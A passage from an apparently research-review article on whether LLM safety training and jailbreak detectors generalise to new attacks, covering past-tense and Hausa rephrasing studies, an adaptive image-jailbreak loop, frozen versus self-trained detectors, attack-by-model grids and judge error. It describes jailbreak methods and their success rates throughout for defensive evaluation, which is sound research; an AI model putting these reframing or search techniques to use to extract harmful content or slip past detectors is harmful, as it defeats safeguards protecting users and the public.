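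GPT-4o, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 almost never answered the original requests, and Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the developers trained these models on the requests, which are public. Questions derived from answers worked more often than paraphrases on these three models, while paraphrases worked better on the other three, which often answered the original requests. This pattern fits the idea that models refuse less reliably when a request is less similar to their training examples. A test on GPT-3.5 Turbo adds some support, since the success rate fell as the new questions became more similar to the original.

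### Tense against language

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) tested tense and language together on three models from late 2025. Its 60 requests were based on crime and manipulation in West Africa, such as advance-fee fraud, meter tampering and making local firearms. Each request appeared in the present, past and future tenses and in a more complicated form that mixed time frames. Native speakers wrote versions in Hausa, a language with relatively little text on the web. Each model answered each version once, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the answer was safe. The table leaves out the mixed form.

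| Model and language | Past: safe | Present: safe | Future: safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, English | 16.7% | 61.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1, Hausa | 15.0% | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 8.3% | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Hausa | 16.7% | 33.3% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, English | 15.0% | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Hausa | 21.7% | 48.3% | 76.7% |

Rephrasing requests in the past tense made every model less safe in both languages. Changing the language had a much smaller effect on average. Across the three models, answers to present-tense requests were about six points less safe in Hausa than in English, while answers in English were about 29 points less safe for past-tense requests than for present-tense ones. This broadly supports the claim that refusal carries across languages better than across tenses. GPT-5.1 is an exception, because its safety on present-tense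 requests halved in Hausa. The claim also doesn't hold for all languages, since earlier work that Said and Sani cite found that translating requests into languages with little training data jailbroke GPT-4 79% of the time.

These figures can't be compared with those from 2024. The models answered 60% of the present-tense requests unsafely, whereas GPT-4o answered only 1% of direct requests in JailbreakBench. Many of the new requests are milder, including ones about exam cheating and tax evasion, and the judge applied a strict standard. Human experts agreed with the judge on 86.7% of 270 sampled answers, and most disagreements were over harmful answers that the judge had missed.

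The effect of the future tense is also hard to interpret. Said and Sani describe it as a shield that makes models refuse, but a judge would also rate a vague forecast as safe, and a question about how people will cheat in ten years invites one. By contrast, the most common kind of unsafe answer presented usable information as a lesson from history.

These models came out more than a year after the past-tense attack, so the study doesn't test whether refusal extends to an unseen attack. It shows that three developers either had not trained against a well-known attack or had decided to keep answering historical questions. Said and Sani take the first view. They argue that a question about how people built a firearm in 1990 has the same potential for misuse as one about how people will build one in 2030, so a model that treats them differently is relying on a crude association between history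 and education.

### Images and the models of 2026

The attack also works on image generators. *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) introduces an automated version called PAST2HARM, which first turns a harmful image request into a question about the past. If the model refuses, the program adds more historical detail and tries again. If the model complies, the program makes the request more extreme. The images became more harmful over the first six or so steps, then less harmful.

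The abstract gives success rates of 83% for Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and 100% for Stable Diffusion XL, an open model. But a table in the paper gives an average of 33.8% for a single past-tense rewording and 62.3% for the adaptive version, with no model above 66%. The number of attempts may explain the difference. Stable Diffusion XL has much weaker safeguards than the other two, so its result is poor evidence about learned refusals.

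The image results are harder to excuse as legitimate history. A past-tense question about fraud can produce a harmless essay, but a forged financial document or a fake newspaper page making false claims about a president is harmful whatever the tense of the request. Future-tense requests again worked less well than past-tense ones. Like the tests on GPT-5.1, however, the image tests came long after the attack was public.

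Evidence on the most recent text models is less direct. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The researchers ran two attack families on all three models, one that uses persuasive arguments and one that searches through many variations of a prompt. Together these succeeded for 2.72% of requests on Claude Fable 5, 5.76% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Claude Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Fixed disguises hardly worked. The researchers conclude that these models stand out for resisting reframed requests, but that repeated search can still succeed.

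Changing the tense is a kind of reframing, so these models would probably resist a single past-tense question better than GPT-4o did. But the study didn't test tense separately, and automatically rewording each question 20 times is already a small search. Newer models also aren't always safer, since Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest a defence that doesn't depend on refusals, in which a separate detector or monitoring of the model's internal activity is used to check the answer. They think recognizing a harmful answer should be easier than anticipating every question that could lead to one.

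## Ten months of user-written jailbreaks against a frozen detector

A jailbreak detector is a separate model that reads a user's prompt, and in some designs the reply, and decides whether the prompt is a jailbreak. An assistant's refusals depend on the same weights that write its answers, so changing them means retraining the whole model, which is expensive enough that safety training often lags months behind the latest attacks. A detector has a single task and can be small, so its developer can retrain it every week or, for an experiment, leave it unchanged while new attacks appear. Testing a detector measures how far its learned recognition of jailbreaks extends, but refusal requires more than recognition, since a model may recognize a harmful request and still answer it.

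The detector gives each prompt a score and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more jailbreaks but also flags more harmless prompts. The miss rate is the share of jailbreaks the detector fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. A miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreaks. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags 9,990 harmless prompts a day, about ten for every jailbreak, and at 0.1% it flags 999.

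### A dated stream of attacks

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them. The researchers recovered 188 archived copies of the site and kept 76 jailbreaks, each a template meant to work with any harmful request.

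The site recorded votes but not how often people used each jailbreak, so the researchers simulated usage by sampling ten jailbreaks for each day. In about half the draws they imitated a novice, who picks a jailbreak with probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). In the rest they imitated an experienced user, who picks one with probability proportional to how fast its net votes are rising.

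The other 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from Reddit, Discord and two other sites. Its labels were too unreliable for training a detector, so the researchers relabeled its prompts, mostly by hand. They inserted a different harmful request into each template that lacked one. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a log of real conversations with a public chatbot, in which the researchers also found 54 jailbreaks.

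### What the frozen detector missed

Piet and colleagues made their detector by fine-tuning Meta's small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the first month of labelled prompts, then ran it unchanged on the other nine months. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Its average miss rate over the nine months was 4% at that false alarm rate and 2% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

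| Detector | False alarm rate | Missed, nine-month average | Missed, last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first month | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Frozen after the first month | 0.1% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The decline is real but small, and it is measured on few prompts. Drawing ten jailbreaks a day gives 280 in four weeks, and JailbreakHub adds perhaps 90 more, so 5.5% is about twenty missed prompts. Because the same templates recur, a handful of them could account for all twenty. The researchers repeated the main experiment ten times and put the uncertainty of the frozen detector's averages at 2 percentage points, but they ran the last-month comparison only once. The rise from 0.2% is probably too large to be noise, but the difference between 4.2% and 5.5% could be noise.

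The frozen detector was trained on one month of relevant examples, and even after nine months it caught more jailbreaks than PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta with general training. PromptGuard missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Drift is the gradual change in the prompts that a detector receives. Having people label each week's prompts for retraining costs too much at the scale of a commercial service, so Piet and colleagues tried self-training. Each week the current detector labels the new prompts, and the researchers add those labels to the training data without correcting them. They then train the next week's detector on everything collected so far. No person labels prompts after the first month.

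Self-training did as well as retraining with every prompt correctly labeled. Both missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false alarm rate and 0.3% at a 0.1% false alarm rate.

The self-trained detector's ability to keep up is better evidence about drift than the frozen detector's decline. A detector can't learn from its own labels to flag an attack that it labels harmless. It improves only if it already catches most of each week's new attacks, so that retraining on them lets it catch slightly different ones the next week. Self-training could therefore keep up only because new attacks mostly resembled recent ones.

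The method fails when the detector starts with too few human labels. With one week of labels instead of a month, it could not reach a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, the self-trained version missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for a version retrained on correct labels. Retraining it every two months instead of every week raised the miss rate to 4.5%, no better than never retraining. Retraining only on the half of the data about which the detector was least certain, to save money, also made it worse. It then missed 2.2% at a false alarm rate of 1%, slightly more than the frozen detector, presumably because its own labels are least reliable on those prompts.

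How similar a new attack is to the old ones also depends on the detector. At a false alarm rate of 1%, TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, missed 6.5% of jailbreaks when frozen and 5.4% when self-trained. With correct labels it missed 0.3%, so it could learn the new attacks but could not recognize enough of them on its own.

### Trying the jailbreak on other requests

Self-training would not help against an attack unlike any before it, so Piet and colleagues built a second method, active monitoring, which looks for jailbreaks by their effect.

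1. An automatic moderation tool checks the assistant's reply. If the reply is harmless, the process stops.
2. A language model splits the prompt into a template and the harmful request inside it.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each asking for a different kind of harm, and sends the results to Mistral 7B.
4. If the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor counts the prompt as a jailbreak.

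The fourth step separates a working jailbreak from a prompt that only produces something unpleasant. If Mistral keeps answering the original request instead of the substituted ones, all ten replies contain the same kind of harm, and the monitor doesn't count the prompt.

At a false alarm rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful reply and 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts. (The paper's introduction gives 4.1% as the share detected, but its results show that this is the share missed.) Most of the difference between the two rates comes from the method's first step, which discards failed jailbreaks along with harmless prompts. Active monitoring did worse than the self-trained detector on this collection.

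The detector did much better on optimized attacks, which a program composes by search. The researchers generated 32 general-purpose attack strings with AutoDAN and 24 with GCG, and combined each string with 50 harmful requests. The table gives detection rates for the prompts that drew a harmful reply.

| Attack | Prompts | Drew a harmful reply | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the self-trained detector |
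|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 79% | 14% |

The frozen detector caught over 99% of the user-written jailbreaks collected over ten months, but only about one in eight optimized attacks. The gap came from the kind of attack rather than its date, since GCG became public in July 2023 and AutoDAN in October, both within the ten months. The researchers had left optimized attacks out of the collection.

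The result also rules out the possibility that the detector scored well for ten months in the main experiment just by spotting harmful requests. That could have worked there, because nearly every jailbreak in the collection contains a harmful request from the same pool and most of the harmless prompts contain none. But it would also have caught the optimized attacks, which contain harmful requests in plain words.

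A developer who relies on self-training would not necessarily notice the arrival of an attack like GCG. As Leong (2026) points out in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a detector whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error message, and correct labels seldom arrive in time to reveal the fall. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, propose a warning for this situation. They measure how far each incoming attack prompt lies from each known attack method in the assistant's internal representations, and calculate for each known method k

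p = (1 + number of reference prompts from k at least as far from k's centre) / (1 + number of reference prompts from k).

A small p means the prompt would be unusual for method k. The system averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm only if even the best-matching known method has fitted poorly three times in a row. This version detected 45.8% of unseen attack sources, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. So many new attacks either resemble a known one or differ in ways this measure can't detect.

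### How clean the split is

*JailbreaksOverTime* separates old attacks from new ones more cleanly than the tests on commercial models do. The classifier stays fixed, so no developer can patch it during the test. Every prompt has a date, which avoids what *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls temporal bias, the error of training on samples newer than the test samples. Users posted these jailbreaks before the detector existed, so nobody selected them for beating it, whereas researchers published many-shot prompting and the past-tense attack because they worked.

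However, Meta released the detector's underlying model in 2024, so its pretraining text may include discussions of the 2023 jailbreaks. Only the labelled examples stop after the first month. Judged by the model's release date, none of these attacks is newer than the detector. A detector pretrained without such discussions might have declined faster.

The researchers also dated each JailbreakChat template from the day it received the most net votes and ignored earlier votes. A template posted in March could therefore enter the stream in June, even though it was as old as the training examples. The overall miss rate also combines new templates with old ones. If a fifth of the last month's jailbreaks used templates absent from the first month, and all the misses were among those, the detector would have missed 27.5% of the new ones, five times the reported 5.5%. Piet and colleagues don't report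 the two groups separately.

Another possible cause of the slow decline is that the detector partly learned where prompts came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained classifiers on 18 public collections of malicious and harmless prompts and measured their AUROC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but 0.912 when each collection was held out entirely. Another classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, nearly all the jailbreaks come from jailbreak websites and forums, and all the harmless prompts come from WildChat. Differences in style between those sources would help a detector just as much in December as in March.

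Finally, the people who wrote these jailbreaks were trying to get past ChatGPT's refusals and had never encountered the detector. Their attacks changed as OpenAI trained against the old ones, but a change that defeats ChatGPT needn't make a prompt look different to a classifier. Someone attacking the detector directly would probably have found its weaknesses much sooner. The experiment supports only the limited conclusion that ordinary users' single-message, reusable jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023 and stayed similar to earlier ones. The frozen detector still caught 94.5% of the last month's jailbreaks at the stricter false alarm rate.

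### From a perfect score to zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report a far steeper fall. GuardNet is their own detector, but the fall concerns a rival that the security company Protect AI offers for free. The measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

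Protect AI's detector scored 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model wrote for the study, some of which probably resembled public attacks. It scored 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues conclude that the detector had memorized familiar attacks and failed completely on attacks published after its release.

The F1 of zero can't be the best F1 at any threshold, as the paper describes it. Half of the 200 prompts are harmful, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.667. The zero must come from a single threshold, at which the detector flagged 1% of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones. Its AUROC was 0.600, slightly better than guessing. GuardNet's own F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71, not far above the 0.667 for flagging everything.

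A more basic problem is that the 200 prompts contain no jailbreaks, only 100 harmful requests in plain words and 100 harmless ones. Protect AI built its detector to find prompt injection, text that a user or a document slips into an application to override the developer's instructions. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* warns that the detector does not detect jailbreaks. The announcement, *NEW to LLM Guard*, explains that the company removed most jailbreaks from the training data because it wanted a separate model to handle them. A plain request for help with fraud is neither an injection nor a jailbreak, so an injection detector should not be expected to flag it.

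Fomin's tests include the control that *GuardNet* lacks. The same detector flagged none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, which were both public before its release. It flagged 73.6% of the prompts in two collections of jailbreaks, and only 4.2% of harmless prompts. So it misses plain harmful requests whatever their age, and it catches most jailbreaks even though its makers disclaim jailbreak detection. One of the two collections, WildJailbreak, appeared in June 2024, after the detector. Even if the detector caught every prompt in the other collection, it must have caught at least about half of WildJailbreak. This is only weak evidence against a collapse on newer jailbreaks, since WildJailbreak draws on tactics that users had tried earlier.

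The order of the dates is also doubtful, because the file history on Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* page puts the upload at about April 2024, around when JailbreakBench became public. Leong acknowledges a similar confusion in his own experiments, where the "shifted" prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so his alarms responded to a changed mix of prompts and did not measure lost accuracy. A fair test of whether Protect AI's detector extrapolates would compare prompt injections from before and after April 2024, with the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts in both periods.

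## Grids of dated attacks and dated models

Whether an attack is new depends on the model it is tried on. A grid shows this for many attacks and models at once, with a column for each attack in order of publication, a row for each model in order of release, and an attack success rate in each cell. If the oldest model is at the top and the newest attack is on the right, the upper-right cells cover attacks that the model's developer could not have trained it to refuse, and the lower-left cells cover attacks that the developer may have known about for years.

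A single cell is weak evidence. If a new attack succeeds on 60% of requests to an older model, the model's refusals may not extend to new attacks, but the model may also refuse poorly in general, or the attack may work on every model. Comparing two models on one attack controls for the attack's strength, and comparing two attacks on one model controls for the model's general weakness. Controlling for both takes four cells, with two attacks each tested on two models.

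### A difference of differences

Take an older and a newer model, an earlier attack published between their releases, and a later attack published after both. Suppose that each cell is a simple sum:

success rate = weakness of the model + strength of the attack − benefit of exposure.

Only the newer model can benefit from exposure, and only against the earlier attack. The benefit is therefore

contrast = (change in the later attack's success from the older to the newer model) − (change in the earlier attack's success from the older to the newer model).

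If the newer model is safer against attacks in general, both attacks' success rates fall by the same amount and the contrast is zero. If it is safer only against attacks its developer had seen, only the earlier attack's success rate falls and the contrast is large.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion provide real numbers for such a table. Besides past-tense requests, they tried ready-made suffixes from JailbreakBench, one for each harmful request, generated automatically with the GCG method. Llama-3 70B judged the answers.

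| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffixes (GCG, July 2023) | 47% | 1% | −46 points |
| Past-tense requests (July 2024) | 47% | 65% | +18 points |

The contrast is 18 − (−46) = 64 points. With 100 requests per cell, its standard error is about 9 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that developers can patch known attacks in later models while those models stay vulnerable to new ones.

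However, the dates fit the design poorly. GCG became public six months before OpenAI released this snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so OpenAI could have trained both models against it. JailbreakBench published the particular suffixes between the two model releases, but a developer could have started defending against suffix attacks before then.

The suffixes also had an advantage on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The program optimized them on Vicuna, an open model made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. ChatGPT ran mostly on GPT-3.5 at the time, so Vicuna learned to imitate that model, and a string that works on Vicuna is more likely to work on GPT-3.5. GPT-4o came out more than a year after Vicuna and may resemble it much less. Its 1% could mean that the suffixes never worked well on it, even without patching. Past-tense requests are ordinary English and aren't tailored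 to a particular model. The contrast may therefore largely reflect how well the suffixes transfer between models.

The change in the past-tense row is also less certain than it looks. It is +18 points with Llama-3 70B as the judge, +14 with GPT-4 and zero with the rule-based judge. Under all three judges, GPT-4o was no better than its predecessor at refusing past-tense requests.

### Eleven attacks on twelve models

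*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger grid, with both attacks and models ordered by date. It applies 11 attacks to 60 harmful questions and tests the resulting prompts on four Llama models and eight GPT models. An attack counts as successful only if the response completely answers the original question.

Attack success rates were generally lower for newer models, most clearly among models of the same family. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training has improved. Some small models also had lower rates than larger ones because they could not follow complicated attacks, which is also why GPT-3.5 Turbo looked safe in the encoding tests of 2023. The models in the upper right of the grid are old and often weak, so a low rate there may have causes other than refusal.

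The attacks range from handwritten role-play prompts that users shared in 2022 and 2023 to a technique from October 2024 that splits a question into harmless-looking pieces over several turns. Ten of the attacks are newer than Llama 2 (July 2023), while none are newer than a model released after October 2024. Because newer models were released after more of the attacks had been published, either general improvement or patching could produce the trend that Huang and colleagues describe. If an attack's success rate changed little across models released before its publication, then fell suddenly in the first models released afterward, that would point to patching. Huang and colleagues discuss the trend by model but do not compare results for attacks published before and after a model's release.

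They also built the attack prompts using Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini as the target or a helper. Newer models may resist these prompts partly because nobody adapted the prompts to those models, as with the suffixes and GPT-4o.

The trend has exceptions. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives results for requests reworded as persuasive arguments, a technique known since 2024. Sent once, without any search, these requests succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1.

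### Thirty attacks on ten models

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) automates the slowest part of building a grid, turning published attacks into working code. One AI agent plans the program from the paper, another writes it, and a third checks it against the plan. The system reproduced 30 attacks dated from October 2023 to December 2025. On average, the reproductions' success rates were within 0.3 percentage points of the published ones, but individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points. The past-tense attack succeeded on 83.9% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with the published 88%.

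They then ran every attack on ten models, with requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the judge. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 74.5% on GPT-4o, 71.4% on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on gpt-oss-120b. Release date alone doesn't explain these averages. Qwen3-14B came out about a year after GPT-4o but was nearly as vulnerable, and gpt-oss-120b came out a few months before GPT-5.1 but was much more resistant.

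Fang and colleagues do not analyse the results by date, but the cells they discuss individually for the two newest models allow a partial check.

| Model and release | Attack and its principle | Attack's date | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Mousetrap: steps for decoding a scrambled request | February 2025 | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | JAIL-CON: two tasks interleaved | October 2025 | 0% |
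| gpt-oss-120b | RTS-Attack: a crime report to complete | October 2025 | 51.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | EquaCode: an equation and code to complete | December 2025 | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | DeepInception: nested fictional scenes | November 2023 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | TAP: a search guided by the model's replies | December 2023 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | AIR: a request made by implicit reference | October 2024 | 78% |
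| GPT-5.1 | Alphabet index mapping: letters replaced by positions | June 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | JAIL-CON: two tasks interleaved | October 2025 | 94% |

These cells show no clear effect of date. An attack published six months before gpt-oss-120b's release succeeded against it most of the time, as did one published two months after, while the newest attack almost always failed. GPT-5.1 resisted attacks from 2023 and 2025 but was vulnerable to one that had been public for a year. The dates are also uncertain. A version of the JAIL-CON paper appeared at an ICML workshop in July 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, so the cell for that pair is doubtful.

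The best evidence of generalization in the table is EquaCode's 2% success rate on gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had already published the model's weights, so it could not have patched the copies people had downloaded. The attack itself works, since it succeeded on every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only five of the 30 attacks succeeded on 20% or more of requests to gpt-oss-120b. One of the five was Mousetrap, which is older, so at most four of the nine attacks published from September 2025 onward reached 20%. But attacks that disguise requests as code, queries or equations averaged only 2.1% on this model, so it may simply refuse that format, as Claude v1.3 refused role play. The grid has no harmless requests in the same disguises to check this.

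The grid also helps check the difference of differences. Fang and colleagues group attacks by how they search for a working prompt. Sampling attacks try many independent versions, while attacks with the victim in the loop revise the prompt based on the target model's answers.

| Kind of search | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 45.0% | 50.9% | +5.9 points |
| Victim in the loop | 71.5% | 26.8% | −44.7 points |

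The contrast is about 51 points, close to the 64 points in the past-tense study. But both groups include attacks from late 2023 to late 2025, so age is a poor explanation for the contrast. Two variants of JAIL-CON account for over two thirds of the sampling group's total on GPT-5.1. One technique that happens to suit one model can therefore produce a large contrast, and a table with a single attack in each row can't separate the effect of an attack's date from that of its other features. A convincing test of dates would need many attacks from before and after each model's release.

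Those attacks would also have to be chosen for some reason other than beating a particular model. For 29 of the 30 attacks, Fang and colleagues chose to reproduce a published result obtained on GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, so high success rates on those models are partly a result of how the attacks were selected.

### A benchmark with undisclosed attacks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs shared benchmarks, published a broader test in October 2026. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful prompts to eight models with downloadable weights, first as plain requests and then disguised by known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% across the eleven attacks they analysed.

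The rise averaged 7.57 points across all eight models but about 21 points for the three smaller ones, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. The rise for gpt-oss-120b was only 3.3 points, which fits its strong results in *Jailbreak Foundry*.

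A model can score as safer under attack because it recognizes the disguise as a trick and refuses, because it fails to understand the disguised request, or because the judge misreads its answer. Maple and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations, and add that developers may train models to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Attacks that used encoding or small changes to the text drew unsafe answers only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, barely more than plain requests, whereas role play and templates reached 35.7%. The rates for encoding may be low because the models could not decode the requests.

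The consortium doesn't disclose which attacks it uses, so that developers can't train against them. This also prevents outsiders from dating the attacks and placing the results in a grid. All the attacks come from existing papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, some of them several years old, so most were probably public before these models came out. The benchmark therefore mainly measures resistance to familiar attacks.

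Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the published success rates. They give three main reasons. Studies define success differently, from any answer that isn't a refusal to a response that fulfils the harmful request. The original tests often used older, more vulnerable models. Attacks optimized on one model or family don't always transfer to others. A rate copied from a paper into a grid would reflect all these differences.

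Comparing successive versions of the benchmark doesn't solve the problem, because MLCommons changed the models, the prompts, the attacks and the judge between versions. An earlier version reported a rise of 19.8 points for text models, and Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller rise in the later version as evidence that models have become safer.

### When the judge is wrong

Every cell in a grid also depends on a judge. Suppose the judge recognizes a share s of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is

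measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

If s and f are the same in all four cells, the measured contrast is the true contrast multiplied by (s − f), because subtracting one measured rate from another cancels the constant f. A judge with s = 0.8 and f = 0.2 would shrink a true contrast of 60 points to 36, but it would not produce a contrast where none exists.

In practice, s and f vary. On 859 human-labelled answers to jailbreak prompts, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those rates held throughout the benchmark, even models that never gave an unsafe answer would score 37.9%, about twice the measured 18.65%. The judge must therefore make far fewer mistakes on most of the benchmark's responses, presumably because many are plain refusals. If the judge wrongly flags safe answers more often when the request is disguised, some of the headline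 rise from 11.08% to 18.65% is judge error.

Huang and colleagues tested earlier judges on 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, leaving out obvious refusals. People had judged 73 of the 330 to be successful jailbreaks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) later compared six judges on the same responses. The success counts in the table are calculated from the accuracy, precision, recall and related scores in the two studies.

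| Judge | Tested by | Agreement with people | Successes declared (people: 73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense study's GPT-4 prompt | Huang and colleagues | 69.4% | 138 |
| JailbreakRadar | Huang and colleagues | 29.1% | 305 |
| HarmBench prompt | Huang and colleagues | 79.7% | 112 |
| Llama Guard with a list of refusal phrases | Huang and colleagues | 77.9% | 0 |
| StrongREJECT | Huang and colleagues | 80.9% | about 26 |
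| StrongREJECT | Mu | 93.0% | 80 |
| JailbreakBench prompt | Mu | 85.5% | 85 |
| JADES | Mu | 95.2% | 77 |
| JailMeter | Huang and colleagues | 97.3% | 74 |

Agreement alone is misleading here because 257 of the 330 responses were failed jailbreaks. Llama Guard agreed with people 77.9% of the time without finding a single successful one. The prompt from the past-tense study agreed with people less often and counted nearly twice as many successes as they did. However, Huang and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o mini, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion had used GPT-4. The test also used selected hard cases, which exaggerates the prompt's errors compared with a normal test, where many responses are obvious refusals.

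StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is, gave very different results when Huang and colleagues ran its instructions on GPT-4o mini and when Mu ran them on an open model without safety training. When Huang and colleagues switched to the more capable GPT-5.1, StrongREJECT detected no successful jailbreaks. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on both its instructions and the model that runs them, and a stronger model doesn't guarantee a better judge. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best in Mu's comparison. JailMeter's score is probably too high, since its developers also chose and labelled the responses.

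Scoring errors distort a grid most when they vary by attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the responses with three judges. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. Many responses contained no refusal because the attacked model had only translated the request back into English.

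Their figures also show that a difference of differences can appear or disappear depending on which judge is used. The next table compares Llama 2 7B with the newer Qwen3-8B on two attacks from 2023, GCG and PAIR. In PAIR, another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

| Judge | GCG, Llama 2 to Qwen3 | PAIR, Llama 2 to Qwen3 | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 34% to 74% | 88% to 90% | +38 points |
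| Fine-tuned classifier | 4% to 24% | 60% to 34% | +46 points |
| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions | 18% to 28% | 8% to 20% | −2 points |

Changing the number of attempts can disrupt a comparison just as much. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 32 points. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave DeepInception five responses instead of one, DeepInception won by 50 points.

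The contrast in the past-tense study is sturdier than this. Its judge used JailbreakBench's instructions, and in Mu's test 64.7% of the successes found with those instructions were real. If the same share were real in all four cells, the contrast would shrink from 64 to about 41 points. It would disappear only if nearly all of GPT-4o's past-tense successes were errors and GPT-3.5 Turbo's were real. That is unlikely, because two other judges also gave GPT-4o high past-tense success rates, 88% and 73%. The doubts about the suffixes are more serious, because even a better judge would not show whether GPT-4o had learned to refuse them or had never been susceptible to them.

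## New techniques that fail and the attacks nobody reports

A grid of attacks and models can only include published attacks, and researchers rarely publish an attack that fails. They usually try an idea on the models available at the time and write a paper only if the models comply. Those models are older than the paper, so each paper adds another case of a new attack beating an older model. This selection would produce some of that pattern regardless of what the models had learned.

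If researchers try 100 new jailbreak ideas on a model and it refuses 95, its safety training has failed to extend to 5% of them. But a reader will see only successful attacks if the researchers publish just the five that work, and may wrongly conclude that the training never extends to new techniques.

More generally, if a share q of ideas work, and researchers publish a fraction a of the successes and b of the failures, then

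share of published attacks that work = q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b).

If 5% of new jailbreaks work (q = 0.05) and researchers publish only the successes, 100% of published jailbreaks work. If researchers also published one failure in ten, the share would be 34%, about seven times the true rate. Correcting for this bias requires knowing b, the fraction of failures that get published, but nobody keeps a register of abandoned jailbreaks.

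The same bias affects individual papers, because most attacks come in many versions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that one success rate is incomplete without the spread across versions. If an attack has 20 versions, each with a true success rate of 30%, and a researcher tests each on 100 requests, the best will score about 39% by luck alone. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers record every search, stopping rule, failed call and retry, and separate the scores that guided an attack from those that measure its final result. This would reveal discarded versions, but not ideas that a researcher gave up before writing anything.

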